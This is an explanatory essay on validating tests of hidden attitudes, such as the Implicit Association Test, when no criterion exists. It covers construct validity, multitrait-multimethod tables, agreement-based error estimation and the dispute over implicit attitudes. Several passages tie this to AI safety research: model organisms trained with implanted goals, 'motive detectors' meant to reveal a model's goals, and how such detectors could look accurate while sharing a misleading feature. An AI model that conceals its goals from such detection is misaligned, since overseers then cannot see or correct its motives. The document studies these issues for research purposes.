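# Validating measures of hidden attitudes when the truth cannot be observed

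## What a criterion is and why hidden attitudes lack one

In psychological testing, a criterion is an independent indication of what a test should measure, and researchers check the test against it. For example, a school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give pupils both and see whether the same pupils do well on each. Dictation is a good criterion because hearing a word and writing it down is very close to what people mean by being able to spell. If the two sets of scores disagree badly, the school knows to distrust the multiple-choice test.

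A test of unacknowledged prejudice is meant to detect hostility towards a group in people who will not admit to it or do not know they have it. The test exists because its makers do not trust what people say about their own attitudes, so they cannot check it by asking. Friends' opinions and the way a person treats colleagues are relevant evidence, but each has other possible explanations, such as politeness or the presence of a manager. Validation, the work of gathering evidence that scores mean what the tester takes them to mean, therefore has to begin without the kind of criterion that makes the spelling case simple.

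### Criterion, ground truth and construct

Ground truth is the actual state of the person, as opposed to any indication of it. Even a dictation test gives only an indication of spelling ability, since a pupil may mishear a word or guess well. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), L. L. Thurstone, a Chicago psychologist who built some of the first attitude scales, argued that a child's true spelling ability is an abstraction, just like the true temperature of a room. We estimate it from several indices, expect them to disagree somewhat, and infer the truth only from how consistent they are. Spelling and prejudice therefore differ in degree, because the gap between indication and truth is small for spelling and few pupils have a reason to distort their results.

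A construct, such as anxiety proneness or unacknowledged prejudice, is an unobserved attribute that researchers postulate to explain test scores and behaviour. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. Thurstone used the word more broadly, for everything a person feels and thinks about a topic, and kept "opinion" for the verbal expression of it. A hidden attitude is one that its holder conceals or cannot report. Someone who conceals an attitude knows what it is, but when the holder cannot report it, there may be nobody who does.

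A motive is a goal or want that explains why someone acts as they do. In Thurstone's example of misleading behaviour, a politician offers a guest friendship and hospitality while hiding his real feelings about the guest. Those feelings are his attitude, and his motive for hiding them may be to win votes.

Thurstone measured attitudes directly, by asking people which statements they agreed with. He assumed that researchers would use his scales only where they could reasonably expect honest answers, and he thought a church school could not expect them when it questioned its own students about the church. By definition, researchers cannot reasonably expect honest answers about hidden attitudes, so psychologists turned to indirect measures, which infer an attitude or motive from something other than the person's own statement of it.

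### Four types of validity

In 1950 the American Psychological Association set up a committee to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its report distinguished four types of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two committee members and published a year after the report, presents the types as differing mainly in what the tester can compare the scores with.

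To assess predictive validity, the investigator obtains the criterion some time after the test. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, gives the example of the SAT, an American admissions test, with later college grades as the criterion. The usual evidence is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 0 means no such relation. Concurrent validity also uses a correlation, but the investigator collects test and criterion at about the same time, as in the spelling example or when a clinical test substitutes for a psychiatric diagnosis.

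A tester can establish content validity without an outside measure by defining a universe of tasks, such as all additions of two single digits, and showing that the test items are a fair sample of it. This works where everyone accepts the universe as a definition of the skill, but nobody has drawn up such a universe for prejudice.

Construct validity applies to tests that claim to measure an attribute for which no criterion and no set of tasks is fully adequate. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs nothing beyond that correlation and a description of the study. But if the test maker says that the test measures anxiety proneness, it could measure academic ambition instead, so the test maker has to show that the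 scores fit a wider network of predicted relations.

Later theorists merged the four types. Bandalos describes the now widely held view that all the evidence contributes to a single judgement about what the scores mean. The older names are still useful for sorting tests by the kind of criterion they have.

### When the criterion is no better than the test

A tester who doubts a criterion will want to check it against a better one. Employers, for instance, have validated selection tests against supervisors' ratings, but Bandalos notes that the ratings often lacked evidence of validity themselves. Counting how much each worker produces is more objective, but it captures only part of the job. Every replacement can be doubted in the same way. Cronbach and Meehl, borrowing a phrase from an unpublished manuscript by R. H. Gaylord, called this the "infinite frustration" of relating every criterion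 to some more ultimate standard, and they saw construct validation as the only way to avoid it. Bandalos suggests that most constructs have no gold standard because, if one existed, there might have been no need for the test. The multiple-choice spelling test is an exception because it is useful even where dictation is available.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate a weak criterion with a hypothetical example. In the Bender-Gestalt test, people copy geometric figures, one of which consists of dots. Suppose a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots have a trait called "compulsive rigidity", and checks this against psychiatrists' ratings of the same trait. If a patient does not count the dots but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid, the usual interpretation is that the test has missed a case.

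The psychologist then asks how the psychiatrist arrived at the rating. The patient was easygoing, but during the interview he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and the psychiatrist based the rating on this and certain other facts. Compulsive rigidity should show itself in a wide range of behaviour. The psychiatrist and the test sampled different parts of that range, and there is no evident reason to consider the psychiatrist's sample better.

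Cronbach and Meehl then add three more tests and suppose that all four correlate positively with the psychiatrist's ratings. They argue that it would be arbitrary to describe this as four tests predicting one criterion, because the data show only that the five measures have some factor in common. Before treating the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard, someone would have to show that the psychiatrist's theory and methods were excellent measures of the trait, which is in doubt. Agreement among the five measures also does not show what the common factor is. It might be rigidity or nervousness in front of professionals.

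### How the Implicit Association Test works

The main human example below is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) states that more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles had reported research using it by 2021. The test remains in use, and *Implementing multiple implicit association tests in Qualtrics* (Ream, Woodcock and colleagues, 2026) explains how to run several IATs on a common survey platform.

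In an IAT on racial attitudes, the participant presses a left or right key to sort words and pictures that appear on a screen one at a time. The categories are White faces, Black faces, pleasant words and unpleasant words, and for much of the test each key serves two of them. The test is based on the idea that people sort faster when two things they associate with each other share a key. The IAT is an indirect measure because participants are never asked for an opinion about anyone. The standard version has 190 trials in seven blocks, and in many studies half of the participants do the combined tasks in reverse order.

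| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | White faces and pleasant words | Black faces and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | Same as block 3 | Same as block 3 |
| 5 | 30 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces and pleasant words | White faces and unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | Same as block 6 | Same as block 6 |

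The score, called *D*, uses only blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7. In the preferred version the clock runs until the participant presses the correct key, so that mistakes count as slow responses. The scoring rules of Greenwald and colleagues discard any trial that took longer than 10 seconds, and exclude anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, because such people are pressing keys without regard to accuracy. The scorer then subtracts the average time in block 3 from that in block 6, and divides the difference by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the response times in those two blocks. Blocks 4 and 7 receive the same treatment, and *D* is the average of the two results:

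*D* = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃) / SD₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / SD₄,₇]

Suppose a participant averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 950 in block 6, then 750 in block 4 and 870 in block 7, with a standard deviation of 300 in both pairs. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives 0.5 and 0.4, and *D* is their average, 0.45. The division matters because generally slow responders also tend to show larger raw differences, whatever their associations. A positive score here means the participant sorted faster when White faces shared a key with pleasant words.

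The IAT's designers interpret a score of zero as no preference. With a criterion, researchers could easily check this by testing people known to have no preference. Without one, they have had to rely on statistical arguments. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher, so the test overstates the proportion of people with an implicit preference for White people by about 30%. In a later analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 participants, Cvencek and colleagues put the neutral point almost exactly at zero, but they relied on a theory about how a person's associations fit together, so anyone who doubts that theory has little reason to accept their result.

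Comparing a measure with what people say about themselves has the same problem. Using data from a public website, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) found in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* that IAT scores under the original scoring method correlated .69 with stated preferences between the presidential candidates George Bush and Al Gore, .29 with stated racial attitudes and .11 with stated attitudes to young and old people. They took a higher correlation as a sign of a better scoring method because they assumed that the IAT and self-report partly measure the same associations. This is a sensible way to choose between scoring methods, but it cannot explain why the correlation for racial attitudes was .29. People may be concealing racial attitudes that the IAT detects, or the IAT may be measuring something other than racial attitudes. The website told visitors that many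 people with an automatic preference for White faces were not prejudiced in the ordinary sense of endorsing negative attitudes or discrimination.

Researchers can study reliability, the consistency of a measurement across repetitions or across parts of the same test, without any criterion. Greenwald and colleagues report that, on average, the parts of a single IAT agree well (.80), but scores from two sittings by the same people correlate at only .50. They consider this adequate for comparing groups but inadequate for diagnosing an individual. Averaging eight sittings over two years raised the figure to .89 in one data set. Averaging reduces noise but does not show what the stable part of the score represents.

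### Why error rates need a criterion

Tests are often used to make yes-or-no decisions. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The base rate is the share of the population that has the attribute, and it strongly affects how likely a flagged person is to be a true case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a certain hidden attitude, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test flags 90 of the 100 true cases and 90 of the 900 others, so half of the 180 people it flags are false positives.

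Investigators can calculate these figures only if they know who the true cases are, and a faulty criterion distorts the figures badly. Suppose they use that same test as the criterion for judging a new test that happens to be perfect. The new test flags exactly the 100 true cases, but only 90 of them are among the 180 people whom the criterion labels as cases. The new test's sensitivity therefore appears to be 50%, and an investigator who trusted the criterion would reject it.

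### Language models and the question they raise

Artificial intelligence may offer a way around this difficulty. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using billions of numerical settings that its developers adjust in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples, to change how it behaves. As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, which researchers with access to the model can record. Researchers also use fine-tuning and similar methods to make model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw so that it can be studied. A motive detector is any method meant to reveal a model's goals, from questioning the model to reading its activations. When the flaw is a goal,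 the researchers know what they tried to implant and can check whether a motive detector finds it. The implanted goal looks like the counterpart of dictation that tests of hidden attitudes never had. The question is whether implanted goals give motive detectors a better criterion than human psychology has had, and whether success against that criterion is good evidence that a detector would find a goal nobody meant to implant.

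## Validity when no criterion exists

Without a criterion, psychologists have judged tests of hidden attitudes by comparing the scores with theoretical predictions and by asking what causes the scores. Statisticians have worked out how to estimate error rates from the agreement between two tests. Each approach replaces the missing criterion with an assumption, which can be as hard to defend as a criterion would have been.

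### Checking a test against a theory

A test's scores have to fit what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network (from the Greek word for law), which is the set of interlocking laws that make up a theory. Some of these laws link observable things to each other, and others link a construct to something observable or to another construct. A construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears, and some of those laws must lead to predictions researchers can check.

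Their imaginary test of anxiety proneness shows how the evidence builds up. Besides predicting sweaty palms, it correlates .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers consider him and .68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, so it is fairly safe to rule out that it measures academic ambition. The support comes from the whole pattern, including the negligible correlations that the theory predicts, because none of these variables is itself the criterion.

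Successful predictions support a measure's validity more when they are varied than when they are similar. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. The questionnaire's makers had derived the scale from patients diagnosed as psychopathic personalities. Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters did. Broadway actors also scored high, as clinicians who knew the questionnaire would have predicted. A theory about disregard for social rules can connect these results, although it is hard to think of a single behavioural criterion that covers both groups.

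People can come to trust a measure more than the criterion it started from. They first had a notion of temperature because some objects felt hotter than others. Then they found that a column of mercury expanded roughly in line with what they felt, and that different observers agreed on the reading. They also found regularities with the thermometer that they could not find by touch, such as samples of one material melting at almost the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. Today, if a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench but the thermometer gives the same reading for both, we trust the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and thought something similar had happened with intelligence tests. Teachers' judgements were the original criterion for those tests, but by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and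 three teachers called the child stupid, a psychologist would not discard the test.

The thermometer is the most hopeful precedent for tests of hidden attitudes, but its makers had two advantages. They could check it roughly by touch, without the problem that people may try to seem less prejudiced than they are. They could also check it against melting points, which stayed the same whoever measured them. Psychology has no group of people whose hidden attitudes are known to be fixed in that way.

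A failed prediction is difficult to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor test of the prediction. They discuss the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots, and an orthodox theory of the time that connected paranoia with homosexuality. If paranoid patients do not show more of the supposed signs of homosexuality in their answers, the researcher learns only that the signs and the theory do not fit together, and either could be at fault. Researchers may revise the theory and keep the test, but Cronbach and Meehl insist that they then check the revised theory on fresh data.

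Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and persistent critic of the IAT, discusses a real example from the test's early history in *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019). In the 1998 study that introduced the race IAT, 26 participants took the test and answered questions about their racial attitudes. The two sets of scores were only weakly related. The test's designers conceded that this was no evidence that the measures agreed, but said it did not damage the case for the IAT, because they did not expect hidden and stated attitudes to correlate. A high correlation would have been welcome too, and a theory that accommodates either result gives a test very little support.

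People may also disagree about what belongs in the network. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

### Separating the trait from the method

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they work in the same way. Some people tick extreme answers on every questionnaire, so their scores on two questionnaires will be related whatever the questions are about. To tell these explanations apart, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and setting out all the correlations in one table.

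In the invented example below, 500 people report their attitudes to Black people and to old people on a questionnaire and take an IAT on each group. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Race, questionnaire | Age, questionnaire | Race, IAT | Age, IAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, questionnaire | (.85) | | | |
| Age, questionnaire | .60 | (.80) | | |
| Race, IAT | .25 | .22 | (.80) | |
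| Age, IAT | .24 | .20 | .55 | (.80) |

Campbell and Fiske first ask for convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Here the two measures of racial attitudes correlate .25, and the two of attitudes to old people correlate .20. Both correlations are modest but, with 500 participants, clearly above zero. A researcher who had measured only racial attitudes might have published the .25 as support for the IAT.

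That would be premature, because the rest of the table shows poor discriminant validity. Discriminant validity means that a test does not correlate too highly with measures of something else. At a minimum, two measures of the same trait should correlate more highly than two measures that share neither trait nor method. The age measures fail this test because they correlate at .20, below the .22 between the race IAT and the age questionnaire and the .24 between the age IAT and the race questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske also require measures of the same trait to correlate more highly than measures of different traits that use the same method. Both traits fall far short, since the race measures correlate at .25 and the age measures at .20, while the two questionnaires correlate at .60 and the two IATs at .55. Their last requirement, that the traits show the same pattern of correlations whatever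 the method, is informative only with three or more traits.

All four correlations between an IAT and a questionnaire are about the same size, so the table gives no evidence that either method distinguishes attitudes to Black people from attitudes to old people. Both methods may be measuring a general dislike of outsiders. The much higher correlations within each method suggest that a large part of every score comes from how people respond to questionnaires or sorting tasks.

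Real tables were often just as poor. In a 1957 study by Burwen and Campbell, attitudes to fathers and attitudes to bosses correlated .64 when both were measured by interview. This is weak evidence of a general attitude to authority, because attitudes to fathers and attitudes to peers, who have no authority, correlated .65 in the same interview. Scores from the interview and from a checklist of descriptive traits correlated .40 for attitudes to fathers and −.10 for attitudes to bosses.

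The approach depends on the methods being very different. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between methods that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between methods that are as different as possible (validity). Agreement between an IAT and a shortened IAT is therefore closer to reliability. Researchers have to judge for themselves how different two methods are, which limits the matrix as a substitute for a criterion.

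### Whether the attribute has to exist

A test can show the expected pattern of correlations with other measures without measuring what its name suggests. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Shoe size would therefore predict reading scores fairly well, even though learning to read does not make feet grow.

In 2004 the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a definition that excludes such cases. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. The tape measure fails as a reading test because differences in reading do not cause differences in shoe size. For the race IAT to be valid on this account, people must differ in some evaluation of Black and White people, and those differences must affect how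 quickly they press the keys.

The definition separates whether a test is valid from whether anyone can show that it is, so even a test with impressive correlations could be invalid. It also allows scores to have causes other than attitudes. In *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, Schimmack cites earlier work showing that attitudes are only one source of differences in IAT scores. For example, a person who is slow to adapt when the keys change meaning could get a high score for that reason. So even if attitudes influence the scores, researchers still need to know how much.

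The account does not explain how to establish what causes the scores when researchers cannot observe the attribute. They could try to change an attitude experimentally and see whether the scores change too, but they would need an independent reason to believe that the attitude had changed.

Michael Kane, an expert on educational testing, objected to making truth a condition of validity. In many testing situations, he wrote in 2013, "talk of Truth seems hollow". For Kane, validation means evaluating the argument for a particular interpretation or use of the scores. A college can show that an entrance exam picks out students who will do well without proving that "academic aptitude" exists as an entity in their heads. Lorrie Shepard, another testing expert, described a case in 1997 that fits Kane's view. Suppose applicants to medical school drop humanities courses for science courses to raise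 their scores on the admissions test, and the test then becomes worse at picking out good students. On Kane's view, the test has become less valid for that use. Anyone who treats validity as a fixed relation between scores and an attribute has to explain how students' choice of courses could change it.

Zhao, a philosopher of science, extended the argument in 2023 to measuring things that may not exist. A company can judge whether a customer survey is useful by whether the changes it prompts increase profits, without deciding whether each customer has an exact quantity of satisfaction. Measurement can also change what it measures. German foresters who wanted to calculate timber yields later planted forests that were easier to count, so their subsequent measurements were accurate partly because they had made the forests fit the method. Zhao concludes that a successful measurement does not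 prove that a matching attribute already existed. Researchers should first establish that a test works for a specific purpose, then develop theories that explain why several useful tests work, and only then consider whether the things those theories postulate exist.

This seems sensible for customer surveys and entrance exams, which have an observable purpose, but it helps less with hidden attitudes. If an employer wanted only to predict which managers would treat Black colleagues badly, that treatment would be the criterion, and the test would not need to reveal anything hidden. But someone who tells a manager that she is secretly hostile to Black people is making a claim about her, and the claim is false if she has no such hostility, however useful the test may be for other purposes. For tests used this way, the requirement of Borsboom and his colleagues is hard to give up, even though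 it comes with no way to check whether a test meets it.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Doctors have a related problem when no definitive test for a disease exists. In 1980 the biostatisticians Hui and Walter showed that researchers can sometimes estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing who is ill. Their method requires giving both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease.

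There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the base rate in each population. In each population a person can be flagged by both tests, by only one of them or by neither. That makes four proportions, but they have to add up to one, so only three are free to vary. Two populations therefore provide six free proportions for the six unknowns. If π is the base rate, the expected share of people flagged by both tests is

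π × Se_A × Se_B + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_A) × (1 − Sp_B)

where Se is sensitivity and Sp specificity. The first part counts true cases that both tests catch and the second counts non-cases that both flag by mistake. The other proportions have similar formulas.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two populations take tests A and B, with these results:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
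|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 81 | 99 | 89 | 731 |
| Population 2 | 365 | 135 | 85 | 415 |

Test A flags 18% of the first population and 50% of the second, a difference of .32. Test B flags 17% and 45%, a difference of .28. If the tests were unrelated, both would flag about 3% of the first population (.18 × .17). In fact, both flag 8.1%, an excess of .0504. The excess in the second population is .14.

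The differences and the excess agreement depend on the base rates and the tests' accuracy. Dividing each excess by .32 × .28 cancels the accuracy and leaves two equations that contain only the base rates. They give 50% for the second population and either 10% or 90% for the first. The 90% solution would mean that both tests are worse than guessing, so the researcher discards it. With base rates of 10% and 50%, test A has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and test B has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

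The method relies on two assumptions instead of treating either test as the criterion, so a faulty criterion cannot make a good test look bad.

One assumption is that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. This is questionable for hidden attitudes. A questionnaire might catch most prejudiced people in an anonymous survey but very few among job applicants, who have more reason to give the approved answers.

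The other assumption is that the tests make independent errors. Among true cases, a miss by one test must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same applies to false alarms among non-cases. Suppose that two tests each have 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity but tend to go wrong on the same people. Suppose also that 59% of true cases test positive on both, where independence would give 49%, and that 6% of non-cases do, where independence would give 1%. If the true base rates are 20% and 50%, the method will estimate sensitivity at 85% and specificity at 97%. These estimates are wrong but reproduce the data exactly, so the researcher could not detect the error from the results.

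In the extreme case, two tests always agree. If their errors were independent, as the method assumes, a test that missed even a few cases would sometimes miss one that the other caught. Under that assumption, perfect agreement implies that neither test makes mistakes (or that both are always wrong, but the researcher has already ruled out tests worse than guessing). The method would therefore give both tests 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity, even if they were meant to detect prejudice but actually detected slow reading. The reported base rates would then be the proportions of slow readers.

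A third population would give nine free proportions for seven unknowns, and the two extra proportions might reveal some violations of the assumptions. A third population would not reveal the problem with the tests of slow reading, because two tests that agree in every population fit the statistical model perfectly, no matter how many populations are added. As with the psychiatrist and the four tests of rigidity, agreement does not show what the tests have in common. Two motive detectors that relied on the same misleading feature of a model's activations would look accurate because they agreed.

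### Does the IAT measure a separate attitude?

This difficulty is central to the dispute over the IAT. Many researchers have used the test believing that people have two attitudes to the same thing, an explicit one they can report and an implicit one that works automatically and that they may be unable to report. Schimmack argues that the available evidence fits a single attitude, which the IAT measures with a lot of error.

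Both sides rely on structural equation modelling. The researcher proposes a set of unobserved variables, called factors, and specifies which measures each factor influences. Software then estimates the strength of each influence, called a loading, from the correlations between the measures. When the factors are uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of a measure's variance (how much people's scores differ) that the factor explains. If the factor really is the attitude, that share is the measure's valid variance.

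*A multi-method multi-trait test of the dual-attitude perspective* (Bar-Anan and Vianello, 2018) has the most extensive data. The study used seven indirect measures and at least three self-report measures for each topic to assess 24,015 participants' attitudes toward race, politics and themselves. A model with separate implicit and explicit attitudes fitted better than a model with a single attitude, and six of the seven indirect measures were more closely related to the implicit factor than to the explicit one. Bar-Anan and Vianello took this as support for the dual-attitude view.

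Schimmack objected that, in the original model, almost none of the agreement between the IAT and its close relatives, such as the brief IAT, came from the sorting task itself. When he fitted a two-attitude model of this kind to the racial measures alone, the two attitudes correlated .66 and the race IAT had 43% valid variance. He then added a method factor, a variable for what IAT-type tasks have in common apart from the attitude. The fit clearly improved, and the valid variance fell to 22%. The method could therefore explain about half of the variance previously attributed to attitude.

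*The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* also directly compares a model with two attitudes to a model with one attitude plus an IAT method factor. The results below use the comparative fit index, on which 1 is the best possible value.

| Subject | Two attitudes | One attitude plus IAT method factor |
|---|---|---|
| Race | .975 | .973 |
| Politics | .991 | .993 |
| Self-esteem | .950 | .938 |

The differences in fit are tiny, and for race and self-esteem they slightly favour the two-attitude model. Small differences are unsurprising because the models include much the same factor under different names. In the two-attitude model for race, the implicit factor is based mostly on IAT-type tasks, and the single-attitude model has a method factor for those same tasks. Model fit cannot show whether that factor reflects a hidden attitude or skill at sorting.

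If an implicit racial attitude exists, other indirect measures should detect it too. One is evaluative priming, in which a face appears briefly before a word and the researcher measures how much the face speeds up or slows down the participant's judgement of the word. But priming had only a low loading on the implicit factor. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, reports the simple correlations for race. The IAT correlated .31 with self-ratings and .24 with priming, so it agreed better with a direct measure than with another indirect one. This counts against separate implicit and explicit attitudes, though not decisively, since priming agreed better with the IAT than with self-ratings (.15).

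Schimmack's 22% also calls for caution because his single-attitude model for race assumes that differently constructed self-report measures share nothing except the attitude. If people hide their prejudice on every questionnaire, that assumption is false, because concealment also makes the questionnaires agree. The common factor would then partly represent what people are willing to admit, and the model would assign anything more that the IAT detected to the method factor. This is the same problem of shared errors, but among self-report measures. Schimmack's best answer is that priming measures, which should also have detected a concealed attitude, performed weakly.

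The estimate also varies between data sets and subjects. Schimmack found 22% for the race IAT in his reanalysis of a 2001 study of 93 students, but 36% in data on the 2008 American presidential election. *The Implicit Association Test* (2019), his summary of the article he later published, estimates about 20% for race and 64% for political orientation, and finds little validity for self-esteem. He calculates that, at 20%, someone with a race score of .30, the average for visitors to the public IAT website, could have a true value anywhere from −.51 (a strong preference for Black people) to 1.11 (an extreme preference for White people).

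Vianello and Bar-Anan replied in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* that other choices, guided by theory, lead to different conclusions from the same data. They accepted that validation was incomplete but considered the IAT the best available candidate for measuring automatic judgement in individuals. Schimmack answered that his model was simpler and fitted better, and that theirs had odd features, such as a negative relation between a political IAT and the IAT method factor. He also set out what each model implies about how well the two attitudes predict other variables. The figures for Vianello and Bar-Anan come from his reproduction of their model. Standard errors are in brackets.

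| Outcome | Attitude | Vianello and Bar-Anan | Schimmack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interracial contact | Explicit | −0.24 (0.05) | −0.49 (0.16) |
| Interracial contact | Implicit | −0.12 (0.06) | 0.09 (0.18) |
| Voting intentions | Explicit | 0.56 (0.13) | 0.88 (0.09) |
| Voting intentions | Implicit | 0.16 (0.14) | −0.17 (0.10) |
| Past voting | Explicit | 0.10 (0.23) | 0.71 (0.10) |
| Past voting | Implicit | 0.66 (0.23) | 0.11 (0.11) |

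In one model, the implicit attitude accounts for nearly all the predictive power for past voting, while in the other the explicit attitude does. The two political attitudes correlate at about .9, so the data can barely distinguish their effects, and small changes to a model can shift the predictive power from one to the other. For interracial contact, Schimmack's estimate of the implicit attitude's effect is too imprecise to rule out the small effect in the rival model. His results show that nobody has established a separate implicit attitude here, but they don't show that none exists.

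In *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?* (2021), Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham did not dispute Schimmack's statistics, but argued that the results were compatible with the IAT as a measure of automatic processes. They use "automatic" to describe the conditions under which people respond, such as a lack of intention or control. Someone could therefore have a single attitude to Black people and express it deliberately on a questionnaire and automatically in a sorting task. Schimmack (2020), in *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham*, objected that they had not defined "valid" or "automatic". He defines validity as the correlation between IAT scores and the actual differences in attitude that a factor represents, and by that standard the race IAT does poorly whether there is one attitude or two.

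In their defence of the IAT, they give up the claim that matters most for hidden attitudes, which is that the test reveals attitudes people are unaware of. If it measures the same attitude as a questionnaire, it does not do that, though it may still be useful when people have reason to lie. Schimmack has called for a preregistered study that combines several methods with outcomes that only the IAT should predict. To choose those outcomes, researchers would need to know of something that a hidden attitude affects and a stated attitude does not.

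## Comparing groups whose attitudes are presumed known

Researchers may have a good idea of who holds a hidden attitude even when they cannot say what it would cause. In a known-groups design, they give a test to two groups they presume differ in an attribute and check whether the scores differ in the expected direction. For instance, a questionnaire about hunting should produce very different scores at a hunting club and at an animal shelter. The researchers need to know only that the groups differ on average, not what any one person thinks.

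### A scale for attitudes to the church

An early example is the scale for attitudes to the church in Thurstone and Chave's *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929). It had 45 statements, chosen from a list of 130, and each had a value for how favourable or hostile it was to the church. A person's score was the average value of the statements he or she agreed with. Thurstone and Chave gave the scale to students and staff at the University of Chicago and to the Chicago Forum, a group from outside the student body.

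Divinity students were the most favourable group and the Chicago Forum was the most hostile. The form also asked people whether they attended church frequently and whether they were active members. Those who said yes to either question were clearly more favourable, on average, than those who said no. Thurstone and Chave admitted that anyone could have predicted this, but they thought it showed at least that the scale "does not give absurd results" where they could make a reasonable prediction.

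Cronbach and Meehl used the church scale to explain the logic of the design. They argued that the scale is meant to measure something other than attendance, so churchgoing is not the criterion. But if churchgoers and other people had scored the same, that would have seriously challenged the scale.

They also thought that a test could match the groups too closely. Test makers choose items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated .95 with age in a primary school would be suspect. A question about date of birth would correlate with age even more closely without measuring intelligence. Similarly, a scale of attitudes toward the church that separated attenders from non-attenders perfectly would probably be an indirect measure of attendance. Researchers therefore want the groups to differ, but cannot say by how much unless they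 already know how attitudes vary within each group.

### Groups that differ in more than the attitude

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, used a known-groups design in one of the three experiments that introduced the IAT. They recruited 17 Korean American and 15 Japanese American students, and dropped one Korean American who got about half of the trials wrong. Japan occupied Korea from 1905 to 1945, so the researchers expected each group to prefer its own people and probably to dislike the other. The students sorted Korean and Japanese surnames along with pleasant and unpleasant words. Because Japanese surnames tend to be longer, a second IAT used shortened versions of them, such as "Kawa" for "Kawabashi".

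On both tests, the students generally sorted faster when names from their own group shared a key with pleasant words. The table gives the difference between the groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. (This is not the IAT score *D*.) By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Difference between the groups (*d*) |
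|---|---|
| Share of family members who are Korean or Japanese | 2.65 |
| Knowledge of the Korean and Japanese languages | 2.37 |
| IAT with shortened Japanese names | 2.04 |
| Share of acquaintances who are Korean or Japanese | 1.89 |
| IAT with full names | 1.88 |
| Rating of how warm they feel towards each people | 1.65 |
| Rating of each people on pairs of opposite adjectives | 0.89 |

The IAT separated the groups better than either direct question about attitudes, as its designers would expect if some students were reluctant to admit hostility. But a few questions about whether the students could speak and read Korean or Japanese separated the groups better still, and those questions do not measure an attitude. Two ethnic groups differ in many ways, and a test that picks up any of those differences will pass this kind of check.

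Greenwald and colleagues were most concerned about familiarity as a rival explanation. The students almost certainly knew the names of their own group better, and people tend to like what is familiar. The two groups' IAT scores were also further apart among students who had more relatives and friends from their own group and knew more of its language, which the researchers considered impressive evidence of validity. However, a student with many Korean relatives also comes across more Korean names, so familiarity predicts the same pattern.

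Their best evidence against the familiarity explanation comes from another experiment, in which 32 students sorted words for flowers and insects, and for musical instruments and weapons. The insect and weapon words were more common in English than the flower and instrument words. If the IAT measured only familiarity, the students should have been faster when insects and weapons shared a key with pleasant words, but they were much slower. Familiarity therefore cannot explain all the results, although it may explain part of the difference between the Korean American and Japanese American students.

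Similar problems arise with tests of sexual interest in children, which people have very strong reasons to conceal. In a viewing-time test, a man rates how sexually attractive he finds people in a series of pictures, while a computer secretly times each rating. Men usually take longer over people they find attractive. This seems to be because they can reject someone on one unattractive feature but need to check several before judging someone attractive.

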